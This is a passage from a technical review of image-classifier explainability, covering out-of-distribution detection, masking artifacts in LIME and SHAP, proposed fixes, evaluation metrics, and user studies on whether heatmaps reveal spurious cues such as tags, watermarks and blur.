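Part of the reason may be which of the classifier's layers a detector uses. Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the concept activations of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. In the last layer, these activations largely overlapped with those of normal images, but in layers 4 and 7 they formed visibly separate clusters. A classifier's last layer should respond little to changes that don't affect the label, so a detector that uses only this layer misses those changes.

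It isn't obvious that a detector should reject images of known classes whose appearance has changed. Full-spectrum OOD detection, which *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on, counts these images as in-distribution and treats rejecting them as an error. This is sensible if the classifier still labels them correctly. Hospital staff with a new scanner don't know that yet, and would rather have the warning until someone has measured the classifier's accuracy on the new scans.

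The hospital can get that warning from a weak detector by averaging its scores over many images. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 57% corresponds to a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect from a single scan. But the average over 400 independent scans has a standard error of only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the shift is about five times the standard error and easy to detect.

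### A familiar image can still get its label from the tag

A low OOD score means that the features the detector measures look ordinary. The classifier may still base its decision on the wrong feature. Photos of horses with a copyright tag are ordinary images in PASCAL VOC, so a perfect OOD detector would accept them, and the Fisher vector classifier would still base the label on the tag.

A stricter threshold can make this worse. The invented horse classifier with the tag term gave a tagged horse a probability of 0.97 and the same horse without the tag 0.62. If a developer accepts only images with probabilities above 0.9, the tagged horse passes and the untagged one fails. The accepted images then look safest, although their labels depend most on the tag.

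## Avoiding unusual inputs created by the explanation method

An image that passes an out-of-distribution check can still get a misleading explanation, because some explanation methods also run the classifier on altered copies of it. LIME, SHAP and similar tools make hundreds of copies with different parts masked, and calculate each part's importance from the classifier's outputs for those copies. A copy with dozens of blacked-out patches is an unusual input even when the original photograph is ordinary.

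### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes copies of the image and, in each copy, paints over randomly chosen superpixels with what *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) calls a reference colour, such as black. By default, LIME uses each superpixel's own average colour (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, *Inpainting Insights*, 2026). It then runs the classifier on every copy and records the output for the class being explained.

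The last step fits a simple formula to these results. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if region $j$ is visible in copy $i$ and 0 if it is masked, and let $y_i$ be the classifier's output for that copy. LIME finds the numbers $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \Big( y_i - b_0 - \sum_j b_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j b_j^2 .$$

The coefficient $b_j$ is the importance of region $j$, and colouring each region by its coefficient gives the heatmap. The weight $w_i$ is larger for copies with fewer masked regions, because those copies are closer to the original. The $\lambda$ term keeps the coefficients from becoming very large.

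Despite that weighting, the formula doesn't describe images close to the original, because typical settings produce no such images. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) used up to 150 regions and 1,200 copies per image, and each region stayed visible with a probability of 0.7. With 150 regions, a copy has 45 masked regions on average, and almost all copies have between 28 and 62. The chance of even one untouched copy is practically zero. The explanation is therefore based entirely on images with about a third of their regions masked, and the classifier probably never saw anything like them in training.

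### A fence that looks important

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in front of a fence, and the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.9. Painting the fence black lowers the probability to 0.3, so the fence seems to matter a great deal. Filling the same area with natural-looking meadow lowers it only to 0.8. If the meadow is neutral, the fence accounts for only 0.1 of the original 0.6 drop, and the black patch accounts for the remaining 0.5.

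LIME's heatmap reflects this side effect. The table gives invented probabilities for all four combinations of the two regions, followed by the coefficients LIME would calculate if all copies had equal weight and $\lambda$ were zero. Each coefficient is then the average difference its region makes to the probability.

| | Black mask | Natural filling |
|---|---|---|
| Horse and fence visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
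| Fence masked | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Horse masked | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Both masked | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Importance of the horse | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Importance of the fence | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With black masks, the fence looks almost as important as the horse. A developer might conclude that the classifier uses fences as a spurious cue and start collecting photographs of horses without fences, even though the classifier hardly needs fixing.

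Masks can also make an important region look unimportant. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a picture from ImageNet's "band-aid" class, including black, the average colour of the whole image and the colours of neighbouring regions. None of the explanations ranked the band-aid as the most important region, although the network's gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. The team found that LIME works poorly when the fill colour is close to the original colour, or when the outline of the region reveals what was there. The same could happen with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because painting it over in its average colour leaves a small rectangle in the usual corner. A classifier that responds to marks there might still predict "horse".

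### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how much masks distort a classifier's predictions. They blacked out small square patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, either in random order or starting with the most or least relevant patches. When half of each picture was black, a ResNet-50's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the mask, since black squares make a picture look somewhat like a crossword puzzle.

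The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, most of the new labels had little to do with the original ones. Masking with the dataset's average colour or random colours instead of black gave similar results. Blurring reduced the distortion, but it doesn't fully remove the information, since a person could still roughly recognise entirely blurred images.

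To test how mask colour affects explanations, LIME was run with eight colours, and the most important regions were compared for every pair. For the ResNet, the overlap was hardly greater than between random explanations. The mask colour has nothing to do with the photograph or with what the classifier learned, so an explanation that depends on it this strongly can't be a reliable guide to either.

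They also masked the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the ResNet's label changed. They used LIME explanations of the ResNet itself, a second ResNet from a separate training run and a vision transformer, and compared these with a random ranking. Masking changed the label about equally often in all four cases. Black patches anywhere tend to change the label, so the test may have been unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and its result doesn't prove that LIME's explanations were worthless. The disagreement between mask colours is better evidence against them.

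Vision transformers allow a different way of removing a region. They convert each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete the region's tokens and leave the rest unchanged, including their positions. A convolutional network can't do this because it needs a complete grid of pixels.

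The transformer usually kept its original label even after tokens covering large parts of the image were deleted, and when the label changed, the new one was still related to the original. In the test with the four rankings, deleting tokens in the order given by the transformer's own LIME explanation changed the label fastest, followed by the explanation of a transformer from another training run. Using the ResNet's explanation or the random ranking had little effect. The explanations also no longer depended on a mask colour, simply because token deletion uses no mask.

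Deleting tokens is an imperfect way to remove part of an image. If a region has an irregular outline, Jain and colleagues delete every token it touches, which also removes a little of the surroundings. An incomplete set of tokens is also an unusual input in principle. However, a transformer they trained with half of the tokens missing behaved almost the same as the standard one, which suggests that the standard one handles missing tokens well.

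The advantage is smaller if the software paints patches black instead of deleting tokens. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classifies as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out patches distorted a transformer's predictions less than a ResNet's, but more than deleting tokens did. A developer therefore has to check how the explanation software removes patches, as well as which kind of network it explains.

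Both groups measure the distortion by comparing how often each label occurs before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of ordinary images that get label $c$ and $q_c$ is its share among masked images, the missingness bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The bias is zero if masking doesn't change the share of images given each label. If a classifier labels half of all ordinary scans "healthy" but 90% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. Some of this shift may be legitimate, since hiding a tumour should make a scan look healthier. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. A developer can roughly check a single explanation by counting the labels the classifier gives to LIME's masked copies of the image. If many copies get an unrelated label, such as "crossword puzzle", the heatmap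 is unreliable.

### Training never settled the answer

One objection to avoiding unusual inputs is that explanations based on them can still be correct. If painting the fence black lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.9 to 0.3, the classifier does behave that way, and the explanation is accurate. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They write that, for a single trained network, the confidence unambiguously dropped because part of the input was replaced. Including masked images in training would have produced a different network, which might have reacted differently.

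Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a feature was important assumes the network learned from its training data to treat that feature as evidence. But if the training data contained no masked inputs, the network never learned how to handle them. Its output on them then depends largely on factors that nobody meant to include in the explanation, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the developer's choice of settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

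They illustrate this with a network that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the software replaces it with a placeholder that never occurs in the training examples. Suppose two training runs produce networks that agree on every real word, and both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. For the placeholder, one network happens to output 0.5 and the other 0.9. The importance of "wonderful" is then 0.45 in one network and 0.05 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

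Their experiments used only text, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to images. The argument still applies, with a black patch as the natural counterpart of the placeholder. It also explains how a masked explanation can be unfaithful. The measurements are correct for the masked copies, but they may not reflect what the classifier used in the original photograph, which has no black patches. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can use this difference between the copies and the original to make a biased classifier look harmless.

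### Training with masks

Hase and colleagues propose adding masked inputs to the training data, a method they call Counterfactual Training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. If the remaining words contain no evidence about the label, the network can do no better than predict from how common each label is, which is a reasonable way to interpret missing information.

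This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On inputs with missing words, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the way the researchers removed the words mattered much less. They caution that the starting weights may still influence the explanations.

Jain and colleagues tested the same idea on images by removing half of the patches during training. The retrained ResNet changed its labels much less when they masked parts of an image, and they could now use the test with the four rankings to distinguish the ResNet's own LIME explanation from a random one. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A more serious drawback is that retraining produces a new classifier. A hospital that wants to understand a classifier already in use can't learn much from explanations of a retrained copy, unless it also puts the copy into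 use. A company that buys access to someone else's classifier usually can't retrain it.

Sridhar and colleagues propose an alternative that needs much less computation. They leave the classifier unchanged and apply a linear correction to its logits, replacing $z$ with $Wz + b$. They fit $W$ and $b$ so that masked images get the same labels as the unmasked originals, and use separate corrections for different amounts of masking. With two classes, each correction has only six parameters. On brain scans, the method improved both LIME and SHAP explanations, although the score they used to measure this also relies on masking.

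If masks push nearly all scans towards "healthy", adding a constant to the "tumor" logit can largely undo the damage. But the correction uses only the logits, so it cannot separate a masked scan with a visible tumour from one without if both produce the same logits. With 1,000 classes, the correction also has about a million parameters to fit, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it may fit its training images without improving results on new ones.

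### Giving unusual copies less weight

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the masks but estimate how normal each masked copy looks. A second network computes an image's similarity to the closest class. They rescale this similarity to an inlier score between 0 and 1, with the original photograph at 1 and a completely grey image at 0. If the similarity is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for the grey image and 0.5 for a masked copy, the copy's inlier score is 0.5.

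The explanation method then multiplies the classifier's probability for each copy by the copy's inlier score. This gives unusual copies less influence in RISE, which adds up many random masks, each weighted by the class probability. For LIME and for methods that slide a single mask across the image, it can make the explanation worse. In the fence example, the black patch lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.3. An inlier score of 0.5 reduces the 0.3 to 0.15, so the drop attributed to the fence grows from 0.6 to 0.75. The multiplication was designed for copies with unjustifiably high probabilities, but Jain and colleagues found that masks often make the probability of the original class too low. Using the inlier score as a weight in LIME's formula would avoid this problem, though LIME would have little usable data if every copy were unusual.

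Qiu and colleagues got mixed results. For RISE on a ResNet-50, the deletion score, where lower is better, improved slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113, but got worse on PASCAL VOC, from 0.187 to 0.212. Their own version of the score improved on both datasets, but it multiplies each probability by the same inlier scores they used to make the explanations, so it isn't an independent test.

The clearest gain was on images where RISE produces almost the same heatmap whatever the picture shows, an estimated 7.4% of cases. On PASCAL VOC images of this type, the brightest point of the ResNet-50's heatmap fell on the labelled object 93% of the time with the inlier scores and 53% without them. This is encouraging, provided that the classifier does use the object.

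For LIME, the only evidence in favor of the new heatmaps is a survey in which 39 people preferred them, on ten images chosen from those where the two versions visibly differed. Such preferences measure how plausible the heatmaps look, not how faithful they are. Training the second network took 68 minutes for PASCAL VOC and 144 hours for ImageNet, on four graphics processors. This training is needed only once per dataset, and scoring a masked copy afterwards is fast.

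### Filling the gap with a generative model

A generative model can replace a masked region with realistic content instead of a flat colour. Lindl and colleagues did this for LIME with LaMa, a fairly small network that reconstructs missing parts of photographs. They compared the altered copies with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two sets of images look to a standard image network. The distance was 6.7 with LaMa and 30.5 with LIME's default colours. It was 56.5 with an older generative model, so generative models don't always produce more realistic images than the default colours. In the band-aid picture, only LaMa's version ranked the band-aid first.

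A good generative model can also restore the object it was meant to remove. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, a few pixels of their edges remained visible outside the mask, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from them. The classifier's confidence stayed high, which would make the rose hips look unimportant. Extending the mask by eight pixels in every direction solved the problem in their examples, but a larger mask also removes more of the surroundings.

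Even without leftover edges, the generative model fills gaps with whatever usually appears there in its training images. If it learned from photographs of riding schools, it might replace a removed horse with another horse, or restore a logo that is usually in the corner. The explanation then depends on correlations in the training data of both the classifier and the generative model. Hase and colleagues tested a similar approach on text, averaging the classifier's output over plausible replacement words suggested by a language model. Accuracy was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best method, possibly because a plausible word can change the meaning of the sentence.

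The model that fills the gaps must be fast, because LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered copies of the image per explanation. Lindl and colleagues considered diffusion models too slow for this, although they produce more realistic images. For a convolutional network, the most practical option is probably to use a fast generative model and inspect some of the copies. For a vision transformer, deleting tokens is simpler if the software supports it, and it avoids introducing a second model's biases.

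### Tests of explanations have the same flaw

Researchers often use masks to compare explanation methods, so the test can be as misleading as the explanation. The deletion and insertion scores, which hide or reveal the most important pixels first, run the classifier on images with large artificial areas. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Painting parts of a black cat black doesn't remove the evidence that the cat is black and may strengthen it.

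Unfamiliar inputs can also make it too easy for an explanation to score well. Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a search that tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, using the same number of classifier runs. When the goal was to find a few words that preserve the prediction alone, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. After they trained the networks on inputs with missing words, scores were often much worse. In their view, it is easier to find a set of words that drives the confidence to 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar.

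Retraining after removal (ROAR) addresses this by training new copies of the network on images with blacked-out pixels, so that masked images are no longer unusual inputs for the networks used in the test. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the method can only evaluate large sets of explanations, not a single heatmap. Jain and colleagues also point out that the explanations describe the original network rather than the retrained ones.

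That difference matters most for spurious cues. Suppose the heatmaps correctly highlight the copyright tag on horse photographs, and a tester removes the highlighted pixels from all the photographs and retrains the classifier. The new classifier learns to recognise horses by their shape, and its accuracy hardly drops. The tester would conclude that the tag was unimportant and the heatmaps were bad, even though the original classifier depended on the tag.

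Zhu and colleagues propose a test called FUD that keeps the original classifier and fills masked pixels with a diffusion model. FUD masks the pixels that the heatmap ranks as least important, fills them, and records how much the classifier's confidence drops. To fill the masked area, the diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, and FUD restores the visible pixels after each step. During the last 5% of the steps, FUD also uses the classifier's gradient to steer the filling away from the class in question, so that the diffusion model doesn't add new evidence for that class.

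With a ResNet-50, the filled images are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. An out-of-distribution detector based on the energy score separated FUD images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.897 for the images used for the insertion and deletion scores. However, ROAD, an older method that fills masked pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, had a similar AUROC of 0.712 without using a diffusion model. FUD takes about four seconds per image, while painting pixels black takes practically no time.

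Zhu and colleagues compared eleven explanation methods, and the one with the best insertion score ranked tenth under FUD. With FUD, the classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as more of the image disappeared, which they take as a sign of reliability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering the filling away from the class may itself help produce a steady decline. They didn't include a random heatmap among the eleven, so it is hard to know what a bad FUD score looks like.

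Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, test heatmaps by replacing regions of the image instead of masking them. They first make an adversarial version of the image, with small pixel changes calculated to cause a wrong label, and then copy regions from it into the original. They compare replacing the most important regions first with replacing the least important first. A useful heatmap should produce a large gap between the two orders, and a random heatmap should produce none.

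The table shows averages over three image datasets and three convolutional networks. It gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the drop when the whole image is replaced.

| Replacement | Heatmap | Drop, most important first | Gap between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.555 |
| Black | Random | 0.763 | −0.001 |
| Filled from neighbours | Grad-CAM | 0.800 | 0.596 |
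| Filled from neighbours | Random | 0.535 | 0.022 |
| Adversarial | Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.533 |
| Adversarial | Random | 0.527 | 0.000 |

With black masks, a test that only removes regions in order from most to least important gives a random heatmap the same score as Grad-CAM. Adversarial replacement and filling from neighbours both give them different scores. Adversarial replacement ranked the explanation methods most consistently across the two removal orders (most important first and least important first) in five of the nine combinations of dataset and network, but filling from neighbours was more consistent than it on all three ImageNet networks. Adversarial replacement also requires an extra calculation for every image. The image experiments didn't include vision transformers. An adversarial region is itself an unusual input, even if the changes are small, so the test may partly measure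 where the network is easiest to fool.

In the last column, the gap between the two orders clearly distinguishes Grad-CAM from a random heatmap even with black masks, because the damage done by the masks themselves largely cancels out. A developer who has only a simple masking tool can therefore take the precaution of running it in both orders, with a random heatmap as a control. This test can show that a heatmap contains some information, but not which explanation method is best. With black masks, the two orders' rankings of the methods were negatively correlated in six of the nine combinations, so the methods that looked best in one order tended to look worst in the other.

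## What explanations of single images reveal about an unknown correlation

Suppose an engineer receives a finished classifier that grades knee arthritis on X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's text tag in the corner of some images. Even an explanation method that avoids the problems with masks may not help, because the engineer has to notice the tag without knowing what to look for. The copyright tag on the horse photographs had suggested that heatmaps can expose such a cue, but several user studies had found that people struggle to use heatmaps to find a model's flaws. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations reveal a cue that the user does not know about.

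A tag in the corner of the inspected image is the easiest kind of cue to find. A cue is harder to find if it is missing from all the inspected images, lies on the object itself, or has no visible shape, as with blur or a change in brightness.

### Networks with a planted cue

Adebayo and colleagues planted the cues themselves, so they knew what each network had learned. They used hand X-rays from five stages of development between infancy and the end of puberty, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital tag, two vertical stripes and a blurred background. In training, each cue appeared on only one class, such as hands from before puberty.

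A network can ignore a cue that its training data offer, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score:

$$P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with cue}) = c \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the network's label and $c$ is the class that had the cue in training. The researchers took images without the cue, kept those that the network did not label $c$, added the cue, and recorded the share whose label changed to $c$ as the score. If 180 of 200 labels change to $c$, the score is 0.90. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

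Many real classifiers probably fall between these limits, because they use a cue only when the other evidence is weak. Finding the cue in such a classifier is likely to be harder than in this experiment. The engineer also can't use the spurious score to search for an unknown cue, because computing the score requires adding the cue to images.

### A visible tag

The researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They report four measures:

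- K-SSD, for "known spurious signal detection", compares the spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag.
- FAM-GT compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the same ideal map. A high value means that the method highlights a tag the network ignores.
- FAM, the "false alarm measure", compares the two networks' maps of tagged images. A high value means that the maps look alike even though only one network uses the tag.
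- CCM, the "cause-for-concern measure", compares the two networks' maps of untagged images. A high value means that the spurious network's maps look normal.

| Images | Method | K-SSD | FAM-GT | FAM | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Hands | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
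| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

K-SSD ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays, so the maps show a tag that the network relies on. But FAM-GT was above 0.4 for every method on the hand, knee and dog images, so the maps also tend to highlight a tag that the network does not use. With plain gradients on the dog pictures, the normal network's map was slightly closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's map was. A bright tag on such a map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

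These SSIM values give a mostly dark map some credit no matter where its bright spots are, because the ideal map is blank except for the tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, avoided this problem by measuring the importance inside the cue directly. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made the watermark a spurious cue. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

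They then divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 if the test image had a watermark and about 1 if it didn't, regardless of which set the network was trained on. Depending on the attribution method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark was a spurious cue or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% or 3%. Watermarks received the most importance in networks trained without them.

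The network trained with the spurious cue had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar test images, but 0.79 on images with evenly distributed watermarks. The network trained on evenly distributed watermarks reached 0.89 on those same images. The heatmaps barely reflected this difference, and most resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier.

Integrated Gradients can highlight a bright watermark partly because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels get larger scores than dark pixels with the same average gradient. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, without changing the picture. With Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark's area then got less importance than the same area without a watermark.

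A network can also use a watermark without treating it as evidence. Suppose a dog's ear has a brightness of 3 and the watermark adds 2, so the ear pixel's value is 5. The network estimates the watermark's strength from a pixel beside the ear, whose value is 2, and computes 5 − 2 = 3. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the ear pixel a score of 5 and the watermark pixel a score of −2. This map is faithful to the computation, but the network uses the watermark pixel only to subtract the watermark from the ear. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and a developer who stopped the network from using it would probably make the network worse.

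Clark and colleagues conclude that these maps mostly reflect how much a structure stands out in the test image. Their evidence is strong for the convolutional network and default settings they used, but they took the absolute value of every score. This removes the minus sign, which distinguishes a suppressor from evidence for "dog" in the ear example, so signed maps might separate the networks somewhat better.

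They also question whether the heatmap in the horse case revealed what the classifier had learned. The evidence in that case is stronger than the heatmap alone, because adding or removing the tag in a picture changed the classifier's label. Although the two classifiers compared had very different designs, a conspicuous tag alone can't explain why only one of their heatmaps had a bright corner.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got better results with some methods in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted cover over the lower part of the image to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. Their main measure is the share of the cue's pixels that rank in the top 10% of the image's pixels by score. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in that top 10%, the method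 scores 0.75, while a random map would average 0.1. They tested only images whose predicted label changed when they added the cue, so the cue certainly affected the prediction.

They compared five post hoc methods, which explain an already trained network, with Attri-Net, a classifier with a built-in explanation. Attri-Net produces a heatmap for each disease and uses a weighted sum of the map's values to decide the label. SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. SHAP scores whole patches of the image, which worked very well for the small tag but less well for the bright lines. Only Attri-Net showed the lines in a way that people could interpret. Guided backpropagation gave the cue a similar score whether or not the network relied on it.

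Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks, but their test images contained the cue, they knew where it was, and no users took part. Their result is a good reason to choose SHAP for testing a suspicion about a tag, but it doesn't show that an engineer would become suspicious by looking at a SHAP map.

### When none of the inspected images has the cue

An engineer who inspects a few randomly chosen images may never see the cue. If a share $f$ of the images has it, the chance that $n$ images contain none is $(1-f)^n$. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, the engineer has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one tag in ten pictures. If only 1% have a tag, that chance falls to about 10%, and the engineer needs about 300 pictures to raise it to 95%. If the images come from a hospital that doesn't use the tag, the engineer won't see it no matter how many images they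 inspect.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which the cue's absence mattered. A classifier that relied on a red patch in its training pictures labelled a sheep without the patch "cow". The Grad-CAM map could not highlight the patch because it was not in the picture.

The spurious network's maps might still look odd in some other way, and CCM is meant to test this. Adebayo and colleagues read their results as showing that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. That reading is natural for guided backpropagation, which had a CCM of 0.75 on the hand X-rays. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity. Taken literally, these scores mean that the two networks' maps looked quite different, which seems to count in favour of these three methods.

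The difference is of little use to the engineer, who has no clean copy of the network to compare it with. A map can differ greatly from the one a clean network would have produced and still look sensible. Two normal networks from separate training runs might also produce maps that differ this much, and the published tables don't include that comparison. Adebayo and colleagues are probably right that an engineer would miss the tag, but the CCM values are poor evidence for it.

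The measure can also give ideal heatmaps and pure noise nearly the same score. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) computed it for invented heatmaps on a task with simple shapes. Ideal maps, which highlighted the cue only for the spurious network, had a CCM of 0.991, and maps of pure noise had 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, estimated an SSIM below 0.00023 for two images of random noise.

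The scale of the pixel values could explain the discrepancy. SSIM includes a small constant $C$ that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. For two unrelated noise images with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2$, SSIM is roughly

$$\frac{C}{2\sigma^2 + C}.$$

This is 0.0004 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.01, although the two images have equally little in common in both cases. A value such as 0.37 is therefore hard to interpret without results for random maps on the same scale.

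An explanation of a whole class can reveal a cue even when no image containing it is available. In a test described in *Attri-Net* (2024), the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with an enlarged heart. The classifier's built-in picture of that class clearly showed the text. The picture for edema, or excess fluid, also showed faint traces of it, although the researchers hadn't added the text to that class. They suggest that this happened because the two conditions often occur together. This check works only if the developer chose a classifier with built-in class explanations from the beginning.

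For ordinary networks, *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures of the features that a class depends on. In one example, a reference dataset lists all five of the most active features for "dog sled" as spurious, and these features dominated the generated pictures.

### When the cue lies on the object

The same part of an image can have both genuine and spurious features. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case in photographs of the back of the eye. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow inside the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. SHAP maps of the paper's classifier highlighted the disc, as a doctor would hope.

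The researchers then tested networks trained only on cut-outs of the disc. When they made the cut-out slightly larger for eyes with glaucoma and left it unchanged for healthy eyes, the AUROC rose to 1.0, a perfect separation. These networks evidently responded to size. This doesn't prove that the classifier for full photographs also does, because the outline of a cut-out is much more conspicuous than the edge of a disc in a full photograph. But that classifier's heatmap would look right whether or not it responded to size, so looking at more heatmaps couldn't show which is true.

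On chest X-rays, the same researchers found cues that were easier for anyone familiar with X-rays to recognise. When a patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, SHAP highlighted the pacemaker as well as the heart. But when the researchers hid the lungs, the maps highlighted areas near the edge of the image for no apparent reason.

The networks performed surprisingly well on X-rays with a box covering the lungs. One trained and tested on such images detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Some conditions remain partly visible outside the lungs, but a radiology resident who was asked to diagnose the covered images found only 2 of 35 cases. This suggests that the networks used information that doctors don't, though the resident could not identify it and the heatmaps did not reveal it.

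*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud et al., 2026) examined how well-placed maps relate to correct labels by comparing 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. Even when the label was correct, on average at most 15.3% of a network's map fell inside the boxes. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still covered real abnormalities more than expected by chance.

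They also looked at diseases that the networks missed. For one vision transformer, 51.4% of these misses were "attentive", meaning that the map covered the abnormality the network failed to report. These included every missed case of an enlarged heart. A reviewer who accepts a label because the map covers a real abnormality would therefore accept many wrong labels. The boxes were coarse and the images came from a single collection, so the percentages may not hold at other hospitals.

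*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared Grad-CAM with human readers and showed that it fell furthest behind them on small findings and complicated shapes. The quality of the maps can also depend on the patient group. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* used insertion and deletion scores to compare Grad-CAM maps from two skin disease classifiers. The difference in quality between skin tones depended on both the network and the score, so an audit with one network and one score can't establish whether the maps work equally well for all patients.

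### When the cue has no visible shape

Blur was much harder to detect than the tag, even for researchers who knew about the blur. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, K-SSD for the blurred background ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 on hands, 0.13 to 0.31 on knees and 0.29 to 0.35 on dogs. Concept scores also failed to detect reliance on blur, although they detected reliance on the tag and the stripes.

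A better heatmap would solve only part of the problem. Blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels, and a heatmap can only show it by highlighting those pixels. Even the ideal map for this cue would highlight the background, and the engineer would probably conclude that the network relies on something there, such as grass or furniture. By contrast, in the group's 2020 study with dogs on fixed backgrounds, people could see a blue sky and name it.

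Changes in brightness cause similar problems. Clark and colleagues trained networks to separate animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC was 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with the label. To test the attribution methods fairly, the researchers encoded each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, so that lightness had its own importance score.

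For all methods except deconvolution, this number was higher for bright images and lower for dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness as a cue. Deconvolution correctly gave lightness slightly more importance in altered images only when the network had learned the cue. But it did no better than the others in the watermark test, and its maps had hardly changed in the earlier test with random upper layers, so it would be risky to choose the method because of this one success.

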